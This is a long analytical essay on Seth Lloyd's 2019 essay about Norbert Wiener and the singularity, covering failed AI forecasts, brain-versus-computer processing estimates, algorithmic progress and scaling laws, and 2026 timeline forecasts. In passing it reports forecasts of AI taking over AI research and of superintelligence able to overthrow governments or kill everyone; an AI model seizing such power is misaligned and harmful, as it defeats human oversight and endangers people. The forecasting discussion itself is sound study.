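# Seth Lloyd's "Wrong, but More Relevant Than Ever" and the claim that more computing power is not intelligence

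## The essay, its starting point in Norbert Wiener, and how it was received

"Wrong, but More Relevant Than Ever" is a 2019 essay by Seth Lloyd, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who works on quantum computers. The essay is about Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), the mathematician who founded cybernetics, and the singularity, a supposed point at which technological progress becomes too fast for people to follow, usually because machines have started to improve themselves. Lloyd expects computers to match the human brain in raw processing power, meaning how many bits they store and how many elementary operations they perform each second, whatever the program. He doubts that this will soon give them human-level intelligence, let alone anything beyond it.

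The essay is the first of 25 in *Possible Minds* (2019), a collection on artificial intelligence (AI) that the literary agent John Brockman edited. Brockman built the book around Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), a popular version of the more technical *Cybernetics* (1948). He let contributors choose whether to refer to Wiener, as he explains in the pre-publication manuscript, a scan of which appears under the book's working title as Epstein Exposed's *Deep Thinking* (2025). Lloyd framed his whole essay around Wiener. In late February 2019 the online magazine Slate ran an adaptation slightly shorter than the manuscript chapter, Lloyd's *Norbert Wiener’s Human Use of Human Beings is more relevant than ever*.

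### What Lloyd takes from Wiener

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication through feedback in machines, animals and societies. In a feedback loop, a system measures the results of its actions and adjusts what it does next. Wiener, in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, describes this as adjusting future conduct by past performance. One example, which Lloyd mentions in passing, is the governor that James Watt fitted to the steam engine, which corrects the engine's speed without anyone working the valve. The engine spins a pair of weighted arms. When it runs too fast, the weights swing outward and pull on a linkage that narrows the steam valve, so the engine slows. When it runs too slowly, the weights sink and the valve opens again.

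Wiener saw that organisms, brains and societies, like engines, consist of interlocking loops. Their parts exchange signals that keep the whole stable, and if a loop breaks down, the system becomes unstable. To understand such a system, we have to follow the information in it. Lloyd calls this Wiener's central insight and thinks nearly everyone now accepts it as an account of how complex living systems work. He adds that it sounds banal today because even refrigerators contain microprocessors. But in 1950 the first digital computers had only just appeared.

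Lloyd also credits Wiener with a part in the origins of modern AI. During the Second World War Wiener worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns, using models that extrapolated an aircraft's path from its past movements. Those movements reflected the pilot's habits, so the models were in effect predicting a person's behaviour. Wiener later brought Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts to MIT, where they did early work on artificial neural networks, which are made of simple units loosely modelled on nerve cells. Lloyd traces deep learning directly to this work. Deep learning trains networks with many layers of such units on examples instead of programming them by hand. It has finally produced what Wiener liked to call Gestalt, the ability to recognise, for example, a tilted circle as a circle even though it looks like an ellipse. Lloyd finds these methods "startlingly effective", though he also discusses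 their limits.

Wiener feared that authoritarian governments would exploit computers, and that democracies would become more authoritarian in trying to resist them. Lloyd thinks the warning still holds. He goes further than in Slate in the manuscript chapter that Epstein Exposed reproduces, where he imagines a totalitarian regime in control of the entire internet. In that chapter he also credits Wiener with foreseeing that automation would raise productivity and put many people out of work.

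In *Possible Minds*, Lloyd (2019) describes Wiener's book as "remarkably prescient" and "remarkably wrong". His harshest criticism is of cybernetics as a theory of society. Wiener had applied feedback to language, law, government and religion, and Lloyd calls these broader applications "an almost unequivocal failure". He argues that the engineering side of cybernetics led to rockets, robots and automated assembly lines, but the social side produced few if any useful changes in how societies organise themselves, even after more than a decade of hype that he compares to the dot-com boom.

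Lloyd bases this judgement on results and does not work through a single social case. To explain where the extension of cybernetics to human beings went wrong, he discusses artificial limbs, an engineering problem, rather than language, law or society. He comes closest to a diagnosis when he remarks that Wiener's emphasis on control kept Wiener from foreseeing a world in which innovation and self-organisation come from below.

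### The case against an imminent singularity

Wiener missed the rise of the digital computer, and Lloyd cites this lapse, among others, as a reason for caution about a far bolder prediction, the singularity. He traces the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in the 1950s, partly influenced by conversations with Wiener, extrapolated from the steady doubling of technologies to a time when progress would outrun human understanding. The standard example of such doubling is Moore's law, the observation that the computing power of chips doubles roughly every two years. At that rate, a chip's power grows by a factor of about a thousand in twenty years and about a million in forty.

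Talk of the singularity faded when early AI disappointed, and revived after the inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. By then it centred on superintelligence, a machine that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task. Kurzweil hopes that people will merge with such machines and live forever. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk feared the machines would be malign.

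More chips alone would not produce runaway improvement in AI. That would also require recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones still. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan, whose book is the subject of the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Removing Humans from the AI Loop*, describes this as an unpredictable feedback loop: once intelligence is both what is being built and what is doing the building, it can start improving itself. Such a loop would amplify each gain, whereas Watt's governor damps every departure from the set speed. Lloyd does not make this comparison himself, but much of his case is that the amplifying loop will not take off.

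His reasoning, put in order, has six steps.

1. *Forecasts of technology fail.* Technologies advance by refinement, run into obstacles and get past them through innovation, and forecasters can anticipate only some of the obstacles and fewer of the innovations. In Lloyd's own work on quantum computers, steps he expects to be easy turn out impossible, and the other way round.
2. *Exponential growth ends.* An atomic explosion grows exponentially until it runs out of fuel. The clock speed of computers stopped rising at a few gigahertz about fifteen years before Lloyd wrote, because the chips had begun to melt, and transistors are now so small that current leaks through them.
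3. *Brain-level hardware will arrive anyway.* Moore's law probably has enough life left for computers to match the brain in bits and in bit flips per second. Lloyd's figure is two to four decades, and the width of the range comes from uncertainty about how much processing a brain does.
4. *Hardware is not software.* Processing power has grown exponentially while many programs have hardly improved. Software companies spend the extra power on features that often make their products harder to use; Lloyd thinks Microsoft Word was at its best in 1995.
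5. *Deep learning covers only part of intelligence.* It is very good at recognising patterns, a job Lloyd assigns to the brain's cortex. That was enough to beat the world champion at Go. It is far from enough for a robot to tidy a room.
6. *Machines learn slowly, as people do, so they will not bootstrap themselves.* They need many examples and often a teacher, and Lloyd compares their education to that of teenagers. What they learn complements human skill. In chess, he holds, people working with computers beat either alone.

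Lloyd thinks computing power will stop doubling, but not before computers have caught up with brains. This is a large concession to the believers, whose curve he accepts up to that point. Since the chips will be good enough by his own account, limits on chips cannot support his conclusion, which has to rest on software, the narrowness of deep learning and the pace of learning. If extra computing power did turn fairly reliably into better software, and deep learning did reach well beyond perception, his main remaining defence would be that learning is slow. But a slow learner may still succeed, and a machine that has learned something slowly can be copied in an afternoon.

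Lloyd's conclusion is modest, more so than some of his phrasing. He recommends taking the singularity "with a grain of salt" and warns against overestimating what information processing can do. The bluntest line in the essay comes from the neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio, who answered "Not a chance" when Lloyd asked whether he worried that computers would soon emulate the functioning of the human brain. That question was about the near future, and Lloyd's own statements about robots likewise describe how far they have to go. He writes that they are "far short" of tidying a room and that human-like movement is "still far away". He gives no date for human-level machine intelligence and does not argue that it is impossible.

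A passage in the manuscript fits this reading. Lloyd suspects that Wiener, if he could see the present, would regard machine intelligence as "different from and co-evolving with" human intelligence, which would hardly make sense if machine intelligence were impossible. Brockman, introducing the chapter, reads it as a call for more modest expectations of deep learning. Whether Lloyd is wrong therefore depends on how fast machines are gaining ability and whether computing power is the reason, not on whether they can be intelligent in principle.

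### Reception

Lloyd's fellow contributors disagreed about this. In Brockman's table of contents, the physicist Frank Wilczek says that natural intelligence's advantages over artificial intelligence look temporary, while artificial intelligence's advantages look permanent. Jaan Tallinn, a co-developer of Skype, warns there of a runaway process that would probably kill everyone. The publisher's description in the manuscript lists Tallinn, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark as deeply concerned, and Rodney Brooks, Daniel Dennett and Steven Pinker as having a very different view. Lloyd is in neither group, although he addressed the same dispute and took part in Edge's *The Possible Minds Conference*.

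Reviewers gave Lloyd little space. The fullest discussion was a paragraph by Evan Selinger, a philosopher at the Rochester Institute of Technology, in the *Los Angeles Review of Books* that October. In *Why Technologists Fail to Think of Moderation as a Virtue*, Selinger (2019) drew on Lloyd's points that Wiener was right about the anxiety automation would cause and that he saw how democracies might drift toward authoritarianism in competing with it. Selinger connected the second point to Russian interference in the 2016 American election and to the AI race with China, but he did not address Lloyd's argument about computing.

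The Kirkus Reviews reviewer named eight of the contributors but not Lloyd. The reviewer cited Pinker as the sceptic on computing power, who attributed recent advances to faster chips and more data and called each system an idiot savant. This resembles Lloyd's complaint that deep learning is narrow, though Pinker gives the hardware more credit. In the passage reprinted in Edge's *How will AI change our lives?* (2019), Kelsey Piper of Vox named Tegmark, Tallinn, Pinker and Russell as examples of the book's contributors. She was struck mainly by how little the experts agreed on, even basic definitions. Mind Matters (2019) quotes her on surveys in which estimates for general AI ranged from 20 years to two centuries.

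One newspaper review blurs Lloyd's central distinction between computing power and intelligence. Rich Lord of the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette*, quoted in Mind Matters' *Possible Minds?*, reported that several of the writers put AI two to four decades away from "matching the power of the human brain". Lord did not say which writers. Lloyd gives the same range, but only for bits and bit flips, and he spends the rest of his argument denying that this amounts to matching a brain.

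The Slate adaptation circulated mostly as an appreciation of Wiener. A digest of arts news ran an extract about Wiener's foresight under the headline *A 20th Century Book That Foresaw Our Questions About AI*. In September 2025 HarperCollins reissued Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* for its 75th anniversary. A German bookseller's listing for the edition includes praise from Lloyd, but it ends his sentence at "a remarkably prescient book" and omits the words "and remarkably wrong".

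The only objection to the substance came from a cybernetics website that reposted the Slate text. The person who posted it suspected that Lloyd had misunderstood Wiener's use of "control", and also something about AI, but did not elaborate. The essay gives grounds for the first suspicion. In saying that an emphasis on control blinded Wiener to innovation from below, Lloyd contrasts such innovation with order imposed from the top, as if control meant command. In cybernetics the word means regulation through feedback, as in Watt's governor, which works without a commander. Brain Pickings (2018) quotes a line in which Wiener sets control and communication against entropy, nature's tendency to degrade whatever is organised. Control in that sense keeps a living thing in order, and it can arise from below. Lloyd uses the word this way earlier in the essay, when he describes Wiener's view of the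 world.

Lloyd's reading of Wiener has some support. A governor holds an engine at a speed that an engineer chose. Feedback of this kind explains how a system stays on target but not where the target comes from, and someone used to thinking in terms of feedback might well overlook a technology that people keep finding new uses for. But Lloyd's case against the singularity does not depend on this disputed reading. It does use Wiener's failure to foresee cheap and powerful computers, which Lloyd attributes to the hardware of the time. The digital computers Wiener knew when he wrote his books ran on vacuum tubes, which were clunky, unreliable and poorly suited to building ever larger machines.

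## The argument from failed forecasts

Lloyd's first reason for skepticism is that earlier forecasts failed. Wiener misjudged where computers were going, and so did the founders of AI research a few years later.

Wiener's case does not support Lloyd's warning against overestimating information processing, because Wiener's big mistake was to underestimate its power.

### Errors in both directions

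Two of Wiener's forecasts about computers were much too pessimistic. By Lloyd's account, Wiener expected the price of a computer to fall from hundreds of thousands of 1950s dollars to tens of thousands, but a far more powerful one now costs a few dollars. In an appendix to *Cybernetics*, he predicted chess programs that would look two or three moves ahead, but within half a century a computer had beaten the world champion.

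Wiener was too optimistic about artificial limbs. In 1950 he thought that limbs controlled by the wearer's nerves, which would also send back information about pressure and position, would soon be available. Seventy years later they were still at a very early stage, because connecting nerves to machinery is hard. Lloyd's other main example of optimism is Herbert Simon, one of the first AI researchers, who declared that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

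Two pioneers made forecasts about computer chess nine years apart, one far too pessimistic and the other far too optimistic. The optimist was Simon. In a study of past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) notes that Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but it took forty. Lloyd's experience with quantum computers is just as mixed.

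A record like this is a reason to widen the range of a forecast, which is different from moving the forecast later. Muehlhauser quotes an unusually explicit forecast from 1959, in which the mathematician I. J. Good said that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". Suppose Good meant that there was a two-in-three chance of the true figure falling between 13 and 30 years, with the uncertainty symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. Then he was giving about a 4% chance that it would arrive within ten years, and well under a 1% chance that it would take more than sixty.

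Suppose a critic convinces him that forecasters are much worse than he thought, and that the factor should be 3. His middle estimate is still 20 years. The chance of waiting more than 60 years rises to about 16%, but the chance of arrival within 10 years also rises, to about 26%, so there is less reason than before to assume it won't arrive in the next decade.

Lloyd can infer a later date from failed forecasts only if they tended to be too early. Some forecasts of human-level AI did err that way, including Good's guess in 1962 of 1978 and his guess in 1970 of about 1994. Muehlhauser also reports a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, in which 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years and another 32% expected them in 20 to 50. All of these forecasts were too early, but the largest group, 42%, said more than 50 years.

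Until intelligent machines exist, a tally of failed forecasts can include only those that predicted them too early, however good or bad the forecasters are. These forecasts fail when their dates pass, but a forecast that is too late cannot be proved wrong until the machines arrive.

Experts also made fewer optimistic forecasts than their reputation suggests. Muehlhauser found that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973, and the collection of published individual forecasts he examined had only three between 1971 and 1992. Some leading thinkers had been cautious all along, including Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who thought in the early 1960s that machines smarter than people were a long way off. But he also warned that technological prophecies are usually "far too conservative", because we extrapolate in straight lines while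 technology grows exponentially. Wiener's forecast of computer prices was too conservative in much this way.

### Checking the history

Lloyd gives no date for Simon's remark. Popular collections such as *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960, which puts the deadline at 1980. The confusion probably arose because the remark was republished. Simon's *The New Science of Management Decision* appeared in 1960 and *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* in 1965, and the reading list *Herbert Simon, 1916--2001* treats them as one work under two titles.

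The context softens the remark somewhat. Simon was predicting which jobs people would still hold in twenty years, and he used the economists' principle of comparative advantage, which implies that even if machines can do everything, people will keep the work at which their disadvantage is smallest. He expected that to be work that required handling rough surroundings flexibly or dealing with others face to face. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judged that the predictions in Simon's 1960 paper on managing corporations by machine held up remarkably well. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon even meant human-level intelligence. But Simon's sentence about what machines would be technically capable of is clear, and by 1980 it was false. Lloyd's example therefore still holds, though ironically Simon's list of work for people looks much like Lloyd's own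 list of things machines do badly.

The von Neumann case is weaker. Lloyd quotes him as predicting that progress "will become incomprehensibly rapid and complicated". The best-known source for von Neumann's idea is a tribute that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published in 1958, a year after von Neumann's death. Smith points out in *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes* that the tribute's famous sentence about an approaching "essential singularity" is Ulam's paraphrase. Vernor Vinge, whose essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* popularised the term, also called the sentence a paraphrase.

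Lloyd's wording is different again, and closely matches an unsourced "working definition" in Singularity Weblog's *John von Neumann and the Original Vision of the Technological Singularity*. Ulam's sentence contains no date, no doubling time and no mention of computers, so it is hard to count as a forecast that could fail. In *Can We Survive Technology* (1955), von Neumann himself worried about a "rapidly maturing crisis" in a world that had grown too small and too poorly organised for its technology.

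Lloyd excuses Wiener for failing to foresee the growth of computing power by saying that the transistor had not been invented yet. But John Bardeen and Walter Brattain built the first one at Bell Laboratories in December 1947, and the company announced it in mid-1948. Wiener may have finished *Cybernetics* without hearing of it, but *The Human Use of Human Beings* came out two years after the announcement. Lloyd's excuse is still partly right, since the computers of 1950 ran on vacuum tubes. The corrected history is arguably more instructive, because it shows that even someone as well placed as Wiener could not foresee what would come of a decisive invention that was already public.

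### Lloyd's own dates

Lloyd argued that technological prediction is chancy, but he also made predictions. The essay predicted brain-level hardware in two to four decades, or roughly 2039 to 2059. In *Communal Intelligence*, a talk that Edge published in October 2019, his estimate for the same milestone had changed to "the next half century or so". He also predicted that there would be no singularity. He called the malign AI that Hawking and Musk feared a silly idea and thought there would be "centuries before such a thing might exist".

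This was a spoken remark about an AI able to take over society, which goes beyond human-level ability. Still, it was very confident, given that he had just been listing the technology's surprises. If Wiener could not foresee in 1950 what computers would cost, it is hard to see how anyone in 2019 could rule out a kind of AI for centuries.

In the discussion after Lloyd's talk, the physicist Frank Wilczek said that nothing made a singularity inevitable. The philosopher David Chalmers asked why it had to be inevitable to be interesting, when a 10% chance would be enough. Doubt about forecasts can justify lowering a probability from 90% to 50%, but it can hardly justify lowering it to zero.

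Edge printed a comment that Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist and Nobel laureate in economics, sent to the same conference. He was puzzled that so many people spoke of what AI "cannot do", since the new AI was less than ten years old and present-tense statements about it went out of date almost at once. He had in mind statements such as that AI does not know what it is talking about and does not enjoy itself. He thought these were trivial as claims about current AI, and that nobody had defended them as claims about AI thirty years in the future. He recalled that when his teacher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was asked in the 1950s whether computers would ever understand language, Bar-Hillel answered "Never", then explained that he meant at least 50 years.

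Kahneman's question about which period a claim covers applies to several of Lloyd's claims, such as the one about robots and untidy rooms. It does not refute Lloyd, because he also defends his view for the longer run with arguments about software and learning. But his long-run case depends on those arguments, since a list of present failings cannot support it.

Kahneman also reminded the debunkers of a failure on their side. He said the "AI winter", a long slump in the field, began when two brilliant people proved what a one-layer perceptron, an early neural network, could not do. The two were Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose book appeared in 1969. This account is too simple, since government cuts and a damning British report also played a part, but Muehlhauser cites a standard textbook according to which funding for neural-network research soon fell to almost nothing. The proofs were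 sound, but they covered only simple networks, and the deep learning that Lloyd admires came from networks with many layers.

### How well people have forecast AI

A forecasting tournament now provides a better test of the argument than anecdotes from the 1950s. The Forecasting Research Institute held it between June and October 2022, with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear war, and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probabilities that participants had given to four AI results that occurred, taken from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

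| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Unlikely things do happen, so a low probability is not necessarily a mistake, but all four results beat expectations. The four are not independent, since one misjudgement about the pace of language models could explain them all. They also test fairly specific skills over three years. Still, in about the best-documented case of careful people forecasting AI, the forecasters were too pessimistic.

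The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. These forecasts fit Wiener's pattern, in which people underrate computing and overrate hardware that has to deal with the physical world. Simon's twenty-year forecast does not fit it, and a handful of cases would be too few to establish it.

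The Forecasting Research Institute also found that individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, which is some evidence against Lloyd's distrust of extrapolation. But a rule that predicted no change did well too, because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, so the result does not show that exponential curves are reliable. The institute found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and people's views on long-run risk, so accuracy about 2025 did not indicate which camp to trust about 2100.

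The evidence on longer-range forecasts is poor. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* examined forecasting exercises looking ten or more years ahead and found little to learn from them, partly because the forecasts were often too vague to score. Terms like "soon" and "far short" would also be too vague to score.

### Estimates in late 2026

Forecasters still both overestimate and underestimate progress, sometimes within a year. The forecasting group AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later raised to 75%. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their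 dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident.

Less than three months later, the group replaced those dates with much earlier ones. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028. The biggest reason for the change was an outside estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI developer. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. They also ran several other calculations, which gave dates from early 2027 to mid-2028,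 but some of these start from the same estimate, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a podcast discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. He gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would leave AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. They agreed that the gap was not huge and that people would need a serious plan under either estimate, which is also Chalmers's point. Erdil's 2040 falls at the early end of the period in which Lloyd expected computers only to match the brain in bits and bit flips.

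These people are not a cross-section of experts. Paul Christiano, who gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, was speaking on the same podcast, in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). Muehlhauser had a similar worry about the older record, where about 70% of the forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists and one man's series of interviews. Lloyd's grain of salt is a fair response to anyone who is sure of 2027, and equally to anyone who is sure it will take centuries.

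Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving AI through better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence so far to give this idea much credence.

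## Computing power, the brain and the role of software

Long before he wrote the essay, Lloyd had calculated a physical limit on the speed of computers. His paper *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, published in *Nature* in 2000, considers a one-kilogram computer limited only by the laws of physics. A system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E of time to move from one distinguishable state to another, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, so it can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second. If all of the computer's mass is counted as energy, using Einstein's E = mc², the limit is about 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Computers of the time performed about 10^10. Lloyd estimated that Moore's law would take 250 years to close the gap, and thought it highly unlikely to last that long.

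Nobody will build such a machine, since it would have to turn all its matter into energy and would behave much like a thermonuclear bomb. The essay deals with engineering limits that chips reach far sooner, which Lloyd explained in his Edge talk of October 2019. When clock speeds stopped rising, designers put several processors on each chip instead. Once transistors shrink below about five nanometres, electrons tunnel through barriers that should stop them, and each transistor holds so few electrons that random variation in their number adds noise. Lloyd said that Moore's law was "fragmenting" into different kinds of hardware rather than ending. His examples were the graphics processors (GPUs) that people were already using for neural networks, and chips that imitate nerve cells.

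Tunnelling was already a worry in 2001, when Lloyd recalled in an Edge interview, *How Fast, How Small, and How Powerful?*, that people had predicted the end of Moore's law many times. In the early 1970s they thought manufacturers could never make components smaller than ten microns, and in 2001 they were saying that electrons would tunnel through insulation only a few atoms thick. "So far nothing has stopped it," he said. Leakage did get worse, so he had reason to take it more seriously in 2019, but a barrier that people had been predicting for eighteen years is weak evidence of when growth will stop.

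Since then the computing power available for AI has grown faster than Moore's law, because companies have bought many more chips. The research group Epoch AI finds that the record capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. One of the largest, in Memphis, cost an estimated $35.8 billion and draws 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). Lloyd's warning about exponentials applies here. Five more years of doubling at that pace would multiply capacity by about 380. Even if each dollar bought ten times as much computing by then, the record site would cost well over a trillion dollars, so a shortage of money or electricity may well limit growth before a shortage of transistors does.

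### How much computing a brain does

In the same 2019 talk, Lloyd gave the calculation behind his comparison of computers with brains. A brain has about 10^15 synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells signal to one another. If each operates 100 times a second, the brain performs 10^17 operations a second. He put its memory at about 10^15 bits, or 125 terabytes, which would fit on a small stack of hard drives. In 2001 he had estimated the brain's processing at 10^15 bits a second, a hundred times less.

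A computer had already passed the higher figure when the essay came out. The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a large system of linear equations, a test called Linpack. TOP500's *No. 1 from June 2018 until November 2019* records that Summit, a machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, took first place in June 2018 with 122.3 petaflops. A petaflop is 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, so Summit was above 10^17 about eight months before Slate published Lloyd's essay. By June 2019, Summit had reached 148.6 petaflops, and for the first time all 500 machines on the list exceeded one petaflop (TOP500, 2019), which put them all above Lloyd's 2001 estimate.

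| | Operations per second | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| Brain, Lloyd's 2001 estimate | 10^15 | bits processed |
| Slowest machine on the TOP500 list, June 2019 | 1.0 × 10^15 | measured arithmetic |
| Brain, Lloyd's 2019 estimate | 10^17 | synaptic events |
| Summit, June 2019 | 1.5 × 10^17 | measured arithmetic |
| Colossus 2, August 2026 | 2.2 × 10^21 | theoretical peak, low-precision arithmetic |

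Lloyd was still expecting parity decades later. He may have meant ordinary computers, though he doesn't say so. If so, he was still too cautious about the hardware, because about fifty of Nvidia's H100 chips, which went on sale in 2022, have a combined peak of 10^17 operations per second.

The mistake about dates helps his argument, however. If a machine with the brain's raw processing power existed in 2018, and it ran scientific simulations and showed no sign of general intelligence, then raw power is not enough. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, is a stronger example. Its developers reported that training took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations. Summit, running at its Linpack speed, would have completed that many in 24 days. This figure is idealised, since training and Linpack use a chip differently, but it suggests that the hardware for GPT-3 existed two years before the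 model did. People still lacked the program, the prepared text and the conviction that training such a model was worth trying.

Summit is a weaker test than it looks, though. Machines had matched the brain's speed by 2018, but nobody had yet used anything close to a human upbringing's worth of computation on one system. A brain that runs at 10^17 operations a second performs about 6 × 10^25 operations in twenty years. Summit would have had to run a single program for more than thirteen years to do as many. Colossus 2, at its theoretical peak, would need eight hours.

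All these comparisons are rough. Even on one machine, the number of operations per second depends on the task. On a second benchmark, which requires moving much more data, Summit managed only 2.93 petaflops, or 2% of its Linpack score, according to TOP500's *HPCG* (2019). Colossus 2's figure is a theoretical peak for 8-bit numbers, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, whereas Linpack measures actual performance with 64-bit numbers.

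Counting operations is harder still for brains, because nobody knows which events should count. Most neurons fire far less often than 100 times a second, which would lower Lloyd's total. But synapses are chemically complex, and one synaptic event may be equivalent to many multiplications. Lloyd himself remarked that the largest amount of information processing in the body happens in DNA and RNA, not in the brain's signalling. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, reviewed the main methods of estimation in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He thought 10^15 operations a second were more likely than not to be enough for human-level performance, given the right software, and put less than a 10% chance on needing more than 10^21, a rate that Colossus 2's peak exceeds.

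The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that comparing computers with the brain makes sense. *The Cul-de-Sac of the Computational Metaphor* (Brooks, 2019) describes experiments in which biologists transplanted the brains of flatworms, which have about 2,000 neurons. When they put a brain in backwards, the worm walked backwards for a while and then improved. Brooks thought this looked more like growth and local adaptation than like a program running. He may be right about the worm, but his objection counts equally against saying that computers have matched the brain and saying that they have not, so it does not particularly help Lloyd's side.

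### Does software stand still?

Lloyd also claims that while computers became exponentially faster, the programs they run "have often failed to advance at all", and he cites Microsoft Word as evidence. Many users would agree with him about Word, but a word processor has no obvious use for a thousand times more computing power, since people don't type any faster. Lloyd adds that once chips stop improving, developers will face hard choices between efficiency, speed and features.

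In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured how much computation it took to train an image classifier as accurate as AlexNet, the network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less. Moore's law would have cut the cost by a factor of 11 over the same period, so AI software improved faster than chips in the years just before Lloyd wrote.

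Language models improved even faster. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), most of them at Epoch AI, estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months (plausible range 5 to 14) between 2012 and 2023.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain where such gains came from. They started from a published estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over the whole period, then removed the main innovations from small models one at a time. These innovations explained less than a factor of ten, and the researchers estimated that other known innovations added less than another factor of ten. They found that most of the rest came from the switch from an older kind of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage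 is modest in small models and grows with the amount of computation.

If they are right, Lloyd draws too sharp a contrast between advancing hardware and stagnant software, because much of the software progress would have made little difference on the computers of 2012. The same finding is a reason to doubt that AI systems will improve AI quickly on a fixed stock of chips.

### The bitter lesson and the better one

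Within weeks of the Slate adaptation, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), published what amounts to the opposing case in *The Bitter Lesson*, though he does not mention Lloyd. Sutton (2019) argued that the main lesson of seventy years of AI research is that general methods that exploit computation work best in the end. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first tried to write human knowledge into their programs, which helped only for a while. Breakthroughs came from search and learning, two methods that keep improving as computation gets cheaper. Chess researchers objected in 1997 that people do not play by brute-force search, and Sutton in effect replied that the method had won.

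On this view, Word is the wrong kind of program to generalise from. Its programmers wrote each feature by hand, so more computing power does not change what it can do. A learning program is different because learning uses computation to produce the program itself.

Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human ingenuity was still needed, but now went into designing the networks and assembling the training data. Image classifiers worked well, he said, because their designers had built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Having a network learn this would make training enormously more expensive. He also thought the approach was nearing its limits, because Moore's law was slowing, only very large companies could afford the biggest training runs, and a self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts while a human brain needs 20.

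Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) soon tested his example about images directly in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*. They removed most of the built-in assumptions by giving a transformer pictures cut into patches. The transformer did worse than conventional networks with about a million training images, but matched or beat them with up to 300 million. This is almost exactly Sutton's pattern, in which built-in knowledge helps until there is enough data and computation to do without it.

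Brooks does better on the other points. People invented the transformer, and if Gundlach and colleagues are right, that one invention accounts for most of a decade's software gains. His complaint about energy also holds up. Colossus 2 draws as much power as 47 million brains but, on Lloyd's figure, does the work of about 22,000. However, Brooks expected the slowdown in Moore's law to stop developers from using vastly more computation, and they have used it anyway by spending more money.

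### What more computation buys

Scaling laws put numbers on Sutton's claim. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how a model's error falls as computing power, data and model size grow. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind published a well-known one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text, and L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The 1.69 is a lower limit on the loss, due to the part of language that no model of this kind could predict.

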